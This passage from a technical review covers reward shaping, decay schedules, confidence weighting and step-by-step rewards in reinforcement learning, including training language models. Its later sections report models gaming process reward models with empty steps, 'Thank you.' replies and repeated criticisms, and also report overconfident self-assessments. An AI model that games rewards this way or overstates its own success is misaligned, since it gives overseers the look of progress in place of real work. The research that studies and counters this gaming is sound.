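The learner ends up with the correct value for the long route and a tenth of the correct value for the short one. It keeps taking the long route forever, even though the reward is now exactly the true task reward. If it had learned the short route's value of 0.81 before the bonus faded, it would have switched once its estimate for the long route fell below 0.81.

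Policy invariant explicit shaping doesn't prevent this. After the first two tries, Q is 0.081 for the short route and 0.066 for the long one, but the advice adds 0.041 to the long route, so the agent chooses it. One more trip raises Q for the long route to 0.125. Even if the advice disappeared then, the agent would never go back to the short route. No value of C is small enough to help unless the agent also explores.

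### What exploration restores

Suppose the learner still chooses a route at random in one episode out of ten after the bonus is gone. Half of these choices fall on the short route, so it takes that route about once every 20 episodes. It needs 15 more tries, or about 300 episodes, before its estimate for the short route exceeds 0.656. After that, it takes the short route whenever it doesn't choose at random.

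The general condition is called GLIE, "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration". The agent must take every action infinitely often in every state that it visits infinitely often, and its policy must gradually become greedy. Murphy reports that Sarsa then converges to the optimal values and policy if the learning rate also decreases suitably, at least when the estimates are in a table. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* notes that Sarsa with any fixed policy instead converges to the values of that policy. The guarantee of policy invariant explicit shaping therefore depends on exploration as well as on the decaying weight. In the small grid, agents began by moving randomly 10 per cent of the time and gradually reduced this to zero.

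The condition doesn't limit how long recovery takes. If the chance of a random choice is 1/n in the nth episode, the learner still tries both routes infinitely often. But with the same learning rate of a tenth, it would need about six trillion episodes to choose the short route at random 15 times on average. Exploration should therefore continue at a useful rate for some time after the bonus has gone, but many programs reduce both on the same schedule.

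Even the formal guarantee fails in large tasks. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that occasional random moves satisfy the condition in small, finite tasks but not when the set of states and actions is large or continuous.

Algorithms that adjust the policy directly can also take a long time to drop a habit. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, explain this for softmax policies, which turn a score for each action into a probability. In the simplest case, the score of each action changes at a rate of

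probability of the action × advantage of the action

so an action the agent rarely takes gains very little, however good it is. Suppose a bonus has lowered the probability of the short route to 1 per cent before fading out. With exact advantages and a step size of 1, training then needs about 350 steps to bring the two routes level. If the bonus has lowered the probability to 0.1 per cent, it needs about 3,300.

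*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example in which a small change to the starting policy greatly changes how long learning takes. Three actions have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and the agent starts by choosing the worst one 94 per cent of the time. If it initially chooses the best action 5 per cent of the time and the second-best 1 per cent, it is close to the optimal policy after 100 updates. If those two percentages are swapped, it needs more than 7,000 updates. A brief bonus for the second-best action could easily cause such a swap.

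These calculations use exact gradients. An agent that learns from samples may never recover. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) proves that with some algorithms, the agent has a positive probability of sampling only one inferior action from some point on.

Mei and Osband's remedy changes the update rather than the reward. It gives rare actions with a positive advantage almost full weight and rare actions with a negative advantage almost none. They prove that this update leads to the optimal policy in small tasks where each state has its own scores, but they also give a counterexample showing that this guarantee can fail when states share parameters, as in a neural network. In an experiment with a neural network, agents still recovered from bad starting policies faster than with the ordinary update.

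### Fading a potential-based term

A designer may also want to fade out a potential-based term, for instance because its potentials are large compared with the true task reward. If the weight on move t is wₜ, the shaping term is

wₜ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)]

The agent gains wₜΦ(sₜ₊₁) on arriving in a state, before discounting, but loses only wₜ₊₁Φ(sₜ₊₁) on leaving it. If the weight has fallen in between, the two amounts don't cancel. For an episode that ends in a state with zero potential, the discounted total is

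−w₀Φ(s₀) + Σ γᵗ⁺¹(wₜ − wₜ₊₁)Φ(sₜ₊₁)

The first part depends only on the starting state, as usual, but the remaining sum depends on where the agent goes. When the potentials are positive and the weight is falling, this sum acts as a small raw bonus for visiting states with high potential.

In the two-route example, take potentials of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 along the long route and zero elsewhere. If the weight falls by d on every move, the remainder for the long route is

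d(0.9 × 0.2 + 0.81 × 0.4 + 0.729 × 0.6 + 0.6561 × 0.8) = 1.466d

and the remainder for the short route is zero. The long route becomes the better choice when d exceeds 0.105. Such a rapid fall is unlikely unless the schedule restarts in every episode. If the weight falls to zero over 100,000 moves of training, the remainder is about 0.000015, a ten-thousandth of the short route's lead.

If the potentials are non-negative, the remainder is at most the largest potential times the amount the weight falls during the episode. Slow schedules are therefore nearly harmless, but a sudden switch-off mid-episode can change which route is optimal. If the weight drops from 1 to 0 just as the agent reaches y₄, the effect is the same as setting F to zero on the last move, and the long route becomes optimal.

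The designer can remove the remainder in either of two ways. One is to use the new weight for the new state:

F = γwₜ₊₁Φ(sₜ₊₁) − wₜΦ(sₜ)

One way to fade the suggestion out is to treat wₜΦ as a potential that changes over time, so all the shaping terms cancel except the first. Bahrpeyma recommends this form, but none of the scheduled methods in that review uses it. The other way is to change the weight only between episodes. The weight is then constant within each episode, and the shaping terms add up to −wΦ(s₀), whatever the agent does.

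In both cases, the optimal policy is the same at every weight, so fading the term out doesn't strengthen the guarantee. It can also force the agent to relearn values. For example, the shaped value of y₄ is 0.2 at full weight and 1 by the end of the schedule.

*PhysEDA* (2026), a study of chip-design tasks, argues that a strong shaping term can dominate the true task reward when training time is limited, so it lowers the term's weight from 1 to 0 along a cosine curve over 200 epochs. In a shorter run of 100 epochs, where the potential altered the scores of actions instead of the reward, the cosine schedule was no better than a small constant weight.

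### Fixed schedules and performance triggers

A fixed schedule ends after a set amount of training, whether or not the agent is ready. The alternative is to lower the bonus's weight as the agent improves. In *LaGEA* (2025), a vision-language model gives a simulated robot arm extra reward on moves where it hasn't succeeded yet, and the weight shrinks as measured success and progress rise.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guide, Then Let Go*, compared the two approaches directly. They trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on household, shopping and science tasks, using GRPO and guidance from a teacher model with 1.5 billion. The guidance was an extra term in the training objective that drew the student's choice of words towards the teacher's, so this wasn't a reward bonus, but the question of when to remove it is the same. Their triggered schedule sets the weight to

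w = max(1 − student's recent success rate / teacher's success rate, 0)

and removes the teacher for good once the student has caught up.

Guidance that never fades can leave students doing much worse than having no teacher. On the science tasks, where the teacher succeeded only 12.8 per cent of the time, students with permanent guidance reached 18.5 per cent, compared with 38.0 per cent for students without a teacher. With the triggered schedule, students guided by the same teacher reached 48.4 per cent. In a separate test with a 3-billion-parameter student, guidance helped less as the student approached the teacher's level and hurt once the student was ahead.

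The next table gives the average success rates for different schedules, each in a run of 150 updates.

| Schedule | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Full weight for 80 updates, then none | 57.2 |
| Cosine, reaching zero after 80 updates | 62.2 |
| Linear, 80 updates | 63.5 |
| Linear, 60 updates | 63.3 |
| Linear, 40 updates | 59.6 |
| Linear, 20 updates | 68.3 |
| Linear, ending when the triggered schedule had ended | 63.9 |
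| Triggered by performance | 69.7 |

The triggered schedule did best, but it beat the best fixed one by only 1.4 percentage points. Huang and colleagues tested each trained model on 384 episodes per task, which alone gives each average a standard error of about 1.3 points. They also didn't repeat the training runs, so luck in training adds uncertainty. The stronger argument for the trigger is that it did well without a search. They found the best fixed schedule only by trying several lengths, and 40 updates did worse than either 20 or 60.

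Moroncelli, Zanetti and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents*, used a trigger to end a teacher's suggestions while training a simulated robot arm. The teacher was a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. It succeeded about 40 per cent of the time by itself. The program consulted it on at most a fifth of the moves, and less often as the average reward improved. Once the reward had risen steadily over several iterations and the improvement exceeded 3, the program switched the teacher off permanently. They chose this threshold because the measured improvement stayed around 2 while agents were stuck.

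The extra training term penalised the agent for moving in a different direction from the one the teacher suggested, but not for how far it moved. Another version used the same trigger but penalised any difference from the suggested movement. The table shows averages over nine versions of the tasks, with six runs each.

| Method | Success at a fixed amount of training (%) |
|---|---|
| PPO without a teacher | 34.2 |
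| Teacher's full movement, then switched off | 35.3 |
| Teacher's direction only, then switched off | 78.1 |

How the agent used the suggestion therefore mattered a great deal, even though both versions faded it out by the same rule. The experiment doesn't show whether the trigger was better than a fixed schedule, because Moroncelli and colleagues didn't compare the two. On a real robot, the trained policies did better than the teacher. They lifted a cube in 70 per cent of 20 trials, compared with 47 per cent for the teacher, and picked and placed one in 80 per cent, compared with 40 per cent.

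Moroncelli and colleagues warn that their trigger may be brittle in very random environments, where a lucky streak could look like progress. A reward bonus can also keep a trigger from firing. Suppose a designer applies Huang and colleagues' formula to the two-route example, using true returns in place of success rates. With a bonus of 0.3 per matching move, the agent's best policy is to shuttle beside the goal. Its true return is then zero, so the weight stays at 1 and the agent has no reason to stop shuttling. With a bonus of 0.1, the agent learns the long route, its return matches the suggestion's, and the bonus disappears. But by then the agent habitually takes the long route, and it can find the short one only by exploring.

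A deadline would end the first of these failures by lowering the weight to zero after a set amount of training, even if the agent hasn't improved. The program has to count moves or cut off long episodes. Otherwise, an agent that shuttles forever would never finish an episode, and a schedule that lowers the weight only at the end of each episode would never advance.

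## Weighting suggestions by how far they can be trusted

A decay schedule lowers the weight of a whole suggestion, including the parts that were right. A confidence weight w(s, a) can vary by state and action, so the agent gets a large bonus where the suggestion is probably right and a small one where it is probably wrong. This works only if the weight is in fact lower where the suggestion is wrong. Putting the weight in the wrong place in the formula also brings back the loops that potentials prevent.

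### Stated confidence and token likelihoods

The simplest way to get a weight is to ask the language model how sure it is, but its answers are usually too high. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had agents repair software and then asked a second agent, built on the same model, how likely each repair was to work. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked models to estimate their chance of success before starting command-line tasks from two benchmarks.

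| Model | Time of the estimate | Average estimate minus actual success rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | after the repair | 38 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | after the repair | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | after the repair | 34 |
| GLM-5.2 | before the task | 13 to 15 |
| Tmax-9B | before the task | 22 to 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | before the task | 38 to 41 |

Agents built on GPT-5.1 were also overconfident on all five benchmarks in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), with average gaps between confidence and success of 0.24 to 0.66. In all three studies, the models judged work by agents like themselves, which is similar to, but not the same as, judging a plan for a reinforcement learning agent.

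The designer can correct overconfidence by rescaling the estimates, but useful weights must also distinguish good suggestions from bad ones. Kaddour and colleagues rescaled the estimates for GPT-5.2-Codex and cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But given one repair that worked and one that failed, the reviewing agents rated the working one higher only 51 to 58 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50. After rescaling, nearly every repair gets an estimate close to the average success rate. Used as weights, such estimates would shrink the whole bonus without favouring the good parts of a suggestion.

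Training can make stated confidence more informative. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a language-model agent for its stated confidence c at each step with

1 − (c − Y)²

where Y is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. On average, this reward is highest when c equals the true probability of success. In a test with recorded attempts at a shopping task, the chance that a step from a successful attempt got a higher confidence than a step from a failed one rose from 46 to 85 per cent. In two text games it rose from 52 to 68 and from 58 to 72 per cent. However, a simple predictor that knew only the step number and the length of the output did better than the trained agent in both games. In live tests, the agent learned mainly to recognise which tasks it would fail. It was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the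 same task, and that is the ability a confidence weight needs, since the designer has already chosen the task.

A program can also estimate confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the words of its plan. These probabilities measure how predictable the text was, and a bad plan can be very predictable. According to *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026), a planning model may distinguish valid from invalid actions internally while its output probabilities do not. Further training can reverse the signal. Before training, the token probabilities of Hathidara's agent predicted success better than its stated confidence did. Afterwards, in two of the three environments, the agent's word choices were more certain on the steps of failed attempts than on those of successful ones. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) attributes a similar decline to ordinary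 reinforcement learning, because a reward for correct answers alone doesn't penalise lucky guesses.

In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), however, token probabilities often gave useful estimates of whether a robot would succeed. The quality of these estimates varied with the task, the model and the moment in the episode, so a designer would have to check them on the task at hand.

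### Agreement between samples

Another way to set weights is to ask the model several times and use the share of answers that agree, as MIRA's filter does when it can't read word probabilities. This works well if errors are independent. If each of three answers has a 0.3 probability of being wrong, all three are wrong only 2.7 per cent of the time. But if the model makes the same mistake every time, all three are wrong 30 per cent of the time, and the mistake gets the highest possible weight. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls these self-consistent errors and uses the term when 15 random samples all repeat the model's wrong default answer.

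Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers to science and mathematics questions, 50 for each question in each run. The correlation between agreement and correctness was positive but only 0.20 to 0.59. When at least 80 per cent of GPT-4.1's answers to a graduate-level science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1 is an old model, so this error rate is weak evidence about current ones. GPT-4.1 was also the most consistent of the three models but was no more accurate than the next smaller one.

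Asking different models helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Kaddour and colleagues found the same problem when models forecast whether agents would succeed. In 87 per cent of cases, their three models agreed before a repair began on whether it would succeed, but only 13 per cent of those shared forecasts were right. When the researchers told the reviewing agents to look for bugs, the models agreed in 44 per cent of cases and were right in 38 per cent of those.

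In the two-route example, a language model that misses the short route will suggest the long route every time, so an agreement test gives the long route a weight of 1.

### Verifiers and the agent's own success

A verifier checks a suggestion independently of the model that made it. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) cites research in which language models could plan worse after criticising their own plans, while the gains came from the feedback of a sound external checker. A sound checker needs formal rules for the task. Without them, designers may use a second language model as the judge, which *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) describes as difficult and perhaps ill-posed.

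Suvarna and colleagues tested such judges by having a model pick one of 32 finished attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each task. On the easier benchmark, a random pick would have passed 42.0 per cent of the time and a perfect judge's pick 85.0 per cent. GLM-5.2's picks passed 64.6 per cent of the time and Qwen3.5-9B's own picks 54.2 per cent. In one task, Qwen3.5-9B rated 31 of its 32 attempts as successes, although only one had worked.

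Even a perfect checker of the kind that Bhambri and colleagues used would accept the long route, which is legal and complete.

The weight can also come from the agent's experience, rising each time the agent succeeds with the suggestion. This needs no judgement from the language model, but a good suggestion may get a low weight early on because the agent can't carry it out yet. Also, an agent that follows the long route succeeds every time, so that route's weight climbs to 1 even though it is a detour.

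### Where to put the weight

Suppose the designer has potentials and a weight for each state and action. The obvious step is to multiply the shaping term:

F = w(s, a)[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)]

Weighting the shaping bonus differently in different states generally changes the optimal policy, for the same reason that fading the weight over time does: the agent gains a state's potential at one weight and loses it at another. If the weight fades slowly, the difference between the two weights stays small, but weights that vary between states can cause a large difference throughout training.

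The start and y₁ in the two-route example form a loop of two states. Their potentials are 0 and 0.2. Suppose the language model is sure about the first move but has little idea what to do at y₁, so the weight is 1 at the start and 0.1 at y₁. The alternative is to put the same weights inside the potential:

Φ′(s) = w(s)Φ(s), F = γΦ′(s′) − Φ′(s)

The potential of y₁ is then 0.02, and the two versions give the agent the following amounts.

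| | Weight on the shaping term | Weight inside the potential |
|---|---|---|
| start → y₁ | 1 × 0.18 = 0.18 | 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 |
| y₁ → start | 0.1 × (−0.2) = −0.02 | −0.02 |
| One cycle, discounted | 0.18 − 0.9 × 0.02 = **0.162** | 0.018 − 0.9 × 0.02 = **0** |
| Endless cycling | 0.162/(1 − 0.81) = **0.853** | **0** |

With the weight applied to the shaping term, the agent gains 0.162 on every cycle. Cycling forever returns 0.853, more than the 0.81 from the short route, so the agent does better by never reaching the goal.

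The first version can also make the detour optimal if confidence drops a little near the goal. If the weight is 1 on the first four moves of the long route and 0.7 on the last, the agent loses only 70 per cent of the 0.525 it gained. The long route then returns 0.814, just more than the short route.

With the weight inside the potential, Φ′ is still a function of the state, so the terms cancel for any weights, even very bad ones. Φ′ still has to meet the usual conditions, including the extra ones for potentials that depend on the action or change during training.

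But a low weight inside the potential has an unwanted meaning. Suppose the weight is 1 at y₂ and 0.2 at y₃, so their potentials are 0.4 and 0.12. The step from y₂ to y₃ now gives 0.9 × 0.12 − 0.4 = −0.29, although the suggestion counts it as progress. The designer wanted to express doubt about y₃, but the formula treats it as a bad place. One way around this is to blend the potential with a neutral guess Φ₀:

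Φ′(s) = w(s)Φ(s) + [1 − w(s)]Φ₀(s)

With Φ₀ = 0.4, the potential of y₃ becomes 0.44 and the same step gives −0.004, close to no opinion.

### Scores from inconsistent rankings

A program can also build the doubt into the potential from the start. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, did so by comparing states instead of weighting them:

1. The program samples pairs of successive states and asks a language model, once or several times per pair, which state is better for the task.
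2. It trains a network to give each state a score σ, so that the probability of ranking b above a is sigmoid(σ(b) − σ(a)).
3. The agent receives the difference in scores, σ(s′) − σ(s), as its reward for moving from s to s′.

Lin and colleagues proved that the scores of two states get closer as the answers become more contradictory. For a single pair, if a fraction c of the answers favour b, the best-fitting difference in score is ln(c/(1 − c)). This is 2.2 when 90 per cent of the answers agree, 0.4 when 60 per cent do, and zero when they split evenly. The agent therefore gets little reward where the model's answers conflict, but the misleading reward is largest where the model is wrong in the same way every time.

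In one test, the researchers took correct rankings for a grid world with two locked doors and flipped 40 per cent of them at random. With one answer per pair, agents learned nothing, but with ten they came close to the best possible return. Probability explains much of the improvement. If each answer is right 60 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, ten answers give a wrong majority 17 per cent of the time and a tie 20 per cent of the time. The test covered only independent errors, which are easier to correct by asking again. If the model instead repeated the same answer for each pair, 40 per cent of the pairs would still be wrong after ten queries.

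Results with actual language models were mixed. Across three grid worlds, GPT-4 ranked at least 98 per cent of pairs correctly, Mixtral 60 to 76 per cent and the small Llama 3 model 54 to 69 per cent. With one answer per pair from either of the weaker models, agents failed at both tasks with locked doors. With five answers per pair from Mixtral, agents trained on score differences learned faster and performed better at the end than agents rewarded with the scores themselves, so some of Mixtral's errors must have been inconsistent enough to cancel out. In a hopping task, though, agents trained on the weaker models' rankings did better with the raw scores than with score differences. The models were prompted to compare speeds, and the weaker models' rankings ended up rewarding the robot for going faster instead of simply moving forward.

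The method lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping because the score differences replace the true task reward instead of adding to it. Bahrpeyma distinguishes such replacements from shaping because policy invariance is meaningless for them unless some construction ties them to the original reward. The differences also leave out the discount factor, and this omission alone can make the long route optimal. Müller and Kudenko identify the risk of a worse policy as the main difference from their own method. Their method learns scores in a similar way but uses them as a proper potential.

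### Learning the weights from true reward

None of these weights depends on whether the suggestion raises the true return. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, learn the weights from exactly that. The agent trains on

r + z(s, a) f(s, a)

where f is a given bonus and z is a learned weight, which may be negative. Training alternates between two loops. The inner loop improves the policy for the weighted reward. The outer loop then adjusts z to raise the true return of the resulting policy.

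The outer loop has to estimate how a change in the weights would change the policy. Hu and colleagues tried three ways to do this. Explicit mapping gives the policy the weights as an extra input, so the program can calculate the policy's response to them directly. The meta-gradient method traces the effect of the weights through the latest policy update, and the incremental version traces it through all earlier updates too.

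They tested the methods on balancing a pole for up to 200 steps, with a harmful bonus that subtracted 0.1 whenever the agent moved the pole closer to upright. Agents that received this bonus unweighted performed poorly throughout. With continuous actions, agents with explicit mapping reached about 130 steps, and agents with either meta-gradient method reached about 180, close to ordinary training without a bonus. With discrete actions, the two meta-gradient methods did better than ordinary training. All weights began at 1 and became negative, which turned the penalty into a reward for the right action. A bonus that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, because reversing its sign corrects it.

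The test was easy for the same reason. One learned weight for the whole task worked faster than separate weights for each state and action, both with this bonus and with a helpful one. The separate weights did best only when the bonus was helpful while the pole leaned right and harmful while it leaned left. With random bonuses between −1 and 1, the best method reached about 170 steps with continuous actions, and all three methods reached about 150 with discrete actions.

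Since the weight z could be zero everywhere, solving both loops exactly would do at least as well on the task as training without the bonus. But the loops only approximate that solution, and until they reach it, the weighted bonus is an ordinary raw bonus.

The outer loop also needs informative true rewards. Suppose an agent in the two-route example takes the long route with probability p. Raising the weight on that route's bonus raises p and lowers the true return, so the outer loop should lower the weight. For a softmax policy, the strength of the signal to do so is proportional to [p(1 − p)]². The signal is about 640 times weaker at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5, so the outer loop barely corrects the weight once the agent habitually takes the long route. Before the agent has ever reached the goal, there is no signal. The pole task avoids this problem because the agent loses a point every time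 the pole falls, and an untrained agent drops it constantly.

### Letting the agent decide how far to trust a hint

The weight can also apply to the agent's actions, with no bonus. Bhatta, Dangol and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware LLM-Guided Policy Shaping for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, choose each action from the mixture

(1 − H) × advice + H × agent's policy

where H, between 0 and 1, measures the language model's uncertainty. They run the model eight times per state, each time with different parts of the network switched off at random, and H rises as the averaged advice spreads over more actions. In a small grid with a key and a door, this succeeded in 99.9 per cent of 1,000 training episodes, compared with 94.0 per cent when they left out the repeated runs. In a larger grid the figures were 99.7 and 72.3 per cent.

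These results come from one random seed, and the advice was hardly flawed. The model had learned from a shortest-path planner and matched its choices 99 per cent of the time. The success rate also counts every episode from the first, so the mixture was succeeding before the agent could have learned much. The agent also cannot overrule advice that is confident and wrong. With H = 0, it would always take the long route, whatever it had learned about the short one.

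Jain and Grossmann (2025), in *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations*, leave both the reward and the choice of action alone. The agent simply sees the hint as part of its observation:

o′ = (o, h, available)

Here o is the usual observation, h is the recommended action, and the last entry is 1 when there is a hint and 0 otherwise. The policy learns from the true task reward how far to follow h in each situation. The agent can't collect extra reward by going in loops, because following a hint earns no reward in itself. Adding an input can't lower the best achievable return, since a policy can ignore it.

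Jain and Grossmann checked 30 hints by hand and found that 73 per cent recommended the optimal action. They then used PPO to train agents on three tasks, with a hint every five steps. The perfect hints came from a planner. The table gives the final success rates in per cent.

| Task | No hints | Language-model hints | Perfect hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Go to a particular door | 74.2 | 75.0 | 96.4 |
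| Pick up an object at a described location | 17.2 | 29.5 | 42.1 |

On the easiest task, agents with hints reached 50 per cent success after 120,000 frames instead of 1.08 million. On the door task, the hints made little difference, though perfect hints would have helped a lot.

Better planning may not explain all of the gain on the hardest task. The language model received the written instruction, but the standard agent apparently did not, so hints could also have shown the agent which object to fetch. When agents could read the instruction, hints raised success only from 15.9 to 20.4 per cent. Agents without the instruction succeeded 18.9 per cent of the time when they received hints every ten steps instead of every five.

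The agent also has to learn how useful the hints are. An untrained policy responds to h at random, so a hint can't guide it to its first success as a bonus can. A policy that has learned to rely on hints also still needs the language model after training, whereas a bonus is used only during training.

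## Step-by-step bonuses in the training of language models

A language model can also be the agent. When it solves a mathematics problem or plans a trip, it receives the true task reward only at the end, for a correct final answer or a finished task. Designers therefore add bonuses for intermediate steps that match an expert's solution or that a second model scores highly.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt and the text so far, each action adds a word or word fragment, and the discount factor is usually 1. The model can't return to an earlier state, because the text only gets longer. But a bonus for each repetition has the same effect as in the earlier loop calculation, except that the text eventually reaches its length limit.

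### Summed step scores

A step-scoring model, or process reward model, reads a partial solution and estimates whether it is correct so far. Training one requires a label for each step, which can come from people or from a program. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a program in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. A language model completed each sample solution eight times from every step, and the program labelled a step correct if any of its completions reached the right answer.

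They then trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, on mathematics problems with PPO. A correct answer earned 5, and each step earned its score, at most 1. The model learned to write many short steps with no content, some only a single word or an emoji. In one sample, "Understand pattern." scored 0.98. Later steps such as "Step nothing." scored about 0.13, but about 40 of those earn as much as a correct answer. The sample's total was about 146.

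The labelling rule helps to explain these scores. It counts a step as correct if a model can still reach the right answer from there, so an empty step after a good start counts as correct. The score therefore measures how promising the text is, much like a potential. When the program adds up the scores, the model receives a reward for every step in a promising position, whether or not it gets closer to the answer.

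Gao and colleagues also padded correct solutions with nonsense or repeated steps, and the padded versions got higher summed scores. A fixed penalty for each step didn't reliably prevent this. Dividing the scores by the number of steps failed when the padding repeated the last sentence often enough.

### Clipping and differencing

Their first remedy, Clip, replaces each step's score with

min(score − η, 0)

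where η is a threshold. Most steps then earn nothing and doubtful ones lose reward, so padding can't raise the total. The penalties still add up, however, so a long correct solution that the scorer misjudges can lose a lot.

The second remedy, Delta, pays for each step the difference between its score and the next one's. If sₖ is the score of step k and the solution has K steps, the rewards are

- sₖ − sₖ₊₁ for steps 1 to K − 2
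- sₖ for step K − 1
- 0 for step K, which earns only the reward for a correct answer.

These terms telescope, but the sum that remains differs from the one under potential-based shaping. The table compares the two for a four-step solution with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8 before the final step. In the potential-based version, the potential is the latest score, starting at 0.5 for the bare prompt and set to zero for the finished solution.

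| Step | Delta | Delta, total from here on | Potential-based | Potential-based, total from here on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.6 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

At step 2, the potential-based total is −0.9 whatever the model writes, because it depends only on the text before that step. The Delta total is the score of step 2, so it changes with what the model writes. The invariance theorem's guarantee therefore does not apply to Delta.

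In practice, Delta works like a bonus added to the advantage, as in MIRA. Gao and colleagues show that training reinforces each step in proportion to its own score plus the reward for the final answer, regardless of later steps' scores. With a reward of 5 for a correct answer and scores between 0 and 1, training can favor a well-scored step over one more likely to lead to a correct answer, but only if their chances of success differ by less than 20 percentage points.

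Delta also gives the model a small incentive to delay its answer. A model that is ready to answer gets no score for the final step, but if it writes one more empty step first, that step earns 0.13 and the answer is still worth 5. The program subtracts the 0.13 from the previous step's score, which is too late to affect the choice. The test with padded solutions couldn't detect this because it compared only the totals for whole solutions. Applying Clip before Delta removes the problem, since no step then has a positive score.

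The next table shows accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90 |
| Correct answers only | 30.58 |
| With summed step scores | 11.16 |
| With Clip | 30.30 |
| With Delta | 30.68 |
| With Clip, then Delta | 31.44 |

The 11.16 per cent was measured at the end of the first pass through the training data, and accuracy fell further afterwards. Both remedies prevented the collapse, but the step scores then added little. Across six models, training with both remedies changed accuracy by between −0.42 and +0.86 percentage points compared with rewarding correct answers alone.

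### Gaming without a sum

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) scores a solution by its lowest-scoring step instead of the sum of its step scores, so an extra step can lower the solution's score but never raise it. With summed scores, training a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed after about 25 updates. The scorer gave high scores to steps that planned the solution and negative scores to wrong calculations, so the model learned to plan without solving anything. With the minimum, training stayed stable for over 200 updates.

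At about update 270, the model began to exploit the minimum score as well. It wrote "Thank you." or nothing at all, because a response with no real steps has no bad steps to lower the minimum. The scorer processes text from left to right, so it can't detect that nothing more is coming. The model was therefore rewarded for stopping too early, rather than for putting off the answer as it had been with summed scores.

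Adding a reward for correct answers on a tenth of the problems prevented this. The model then averaged 53.3 per cent over five benchmarks, compared with 49.3 for a model trained on step scores alone and 48.3 for one rewarded only for correct answers, on every problem. Nearly all of the five-point lead over the last model came from one benchmark, but combining the two rewards also gave the best results with two other base models.

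Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on step scores alone, with no reward for correct answers. They tried two scorers, using the last step's score as the reward with one and the lowest step score with the other, rather than a sum. In the first run, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4 per cent. In the second, it reached the maximum of 1.0 within 100 updates, by which time the model answered every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

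The problems came from AIME, a hard mathematics competition, so a small model would have got most of them wrong anyway. Rewording the answers gave stronger evidence of gaming. Training had raised the average score on new problems from 0.246 to 0.641, but when the researchers had the trained model's solutions rephrased without changing the mathematics, the score fell to 0.472, so 43 per cent of the gain came from style.

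Rewards for resembling human work have the same weakness. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that learned to criticise answers and was rewarded when its criticisms resembled human ones. At first the reward measured how many human criticisms the model covered, so the model wrote far too many criticisms. A measure that also penalised unmatched criticisms worked for longer, but eventually the model repeated identical criticisms, and its reward for similarity rose while its reward for correct judgements fell.

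### Similarity to an expert's steps

Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to reward similarity that leaves nothing to accumulate. They split each expert solution into steps and turned every step into a separate exercise. The model sees the problem and the expert's earlier steps, reasons freely, and then writes the next step. Its reward is

2M / T

where M is the number of matching elements and T is the combined length of the two steps. The program finds the longest stretch the two have in common, then looks for further matches on either side of it. An exact copy earns 1, and an answer in the wrong format earns −1. The free reasoning doesn't count.

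The exercise ends after one step, so the model can't gain by repeating itself or putting off the answer. But because the measure compares text rather than meaning, it can score a wrong answer above a correct one. Suppose the expert wrote "x = 3" and the program compares characters. The wrong answer "x = 8" matches four of the five characters and earns 0.8, while the correct "3 = x" earns only 0.6.

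This stage also doesn't use the true task reward, so the best policy is to copy the expert, including any detours. In the two-route example, a model trained this way would take the long route however small the bonus was. Deng and colleagues therefore tested a second stage that rewards only correct final answers, which has the same purpose as a decay schedule.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 1,000 hard problems with solutions by DeepSeek R1. The table shows the average over competition-level tests.

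| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| Word-for-word imitation of the expert's reasoning | 16.6 |
| Final answers only | 24.5 |
| Similarity of the whole solution | 25.9 |
| Similarity step by step | 27.6 |
| Similarity step by step, then final answers only | 28.3 |

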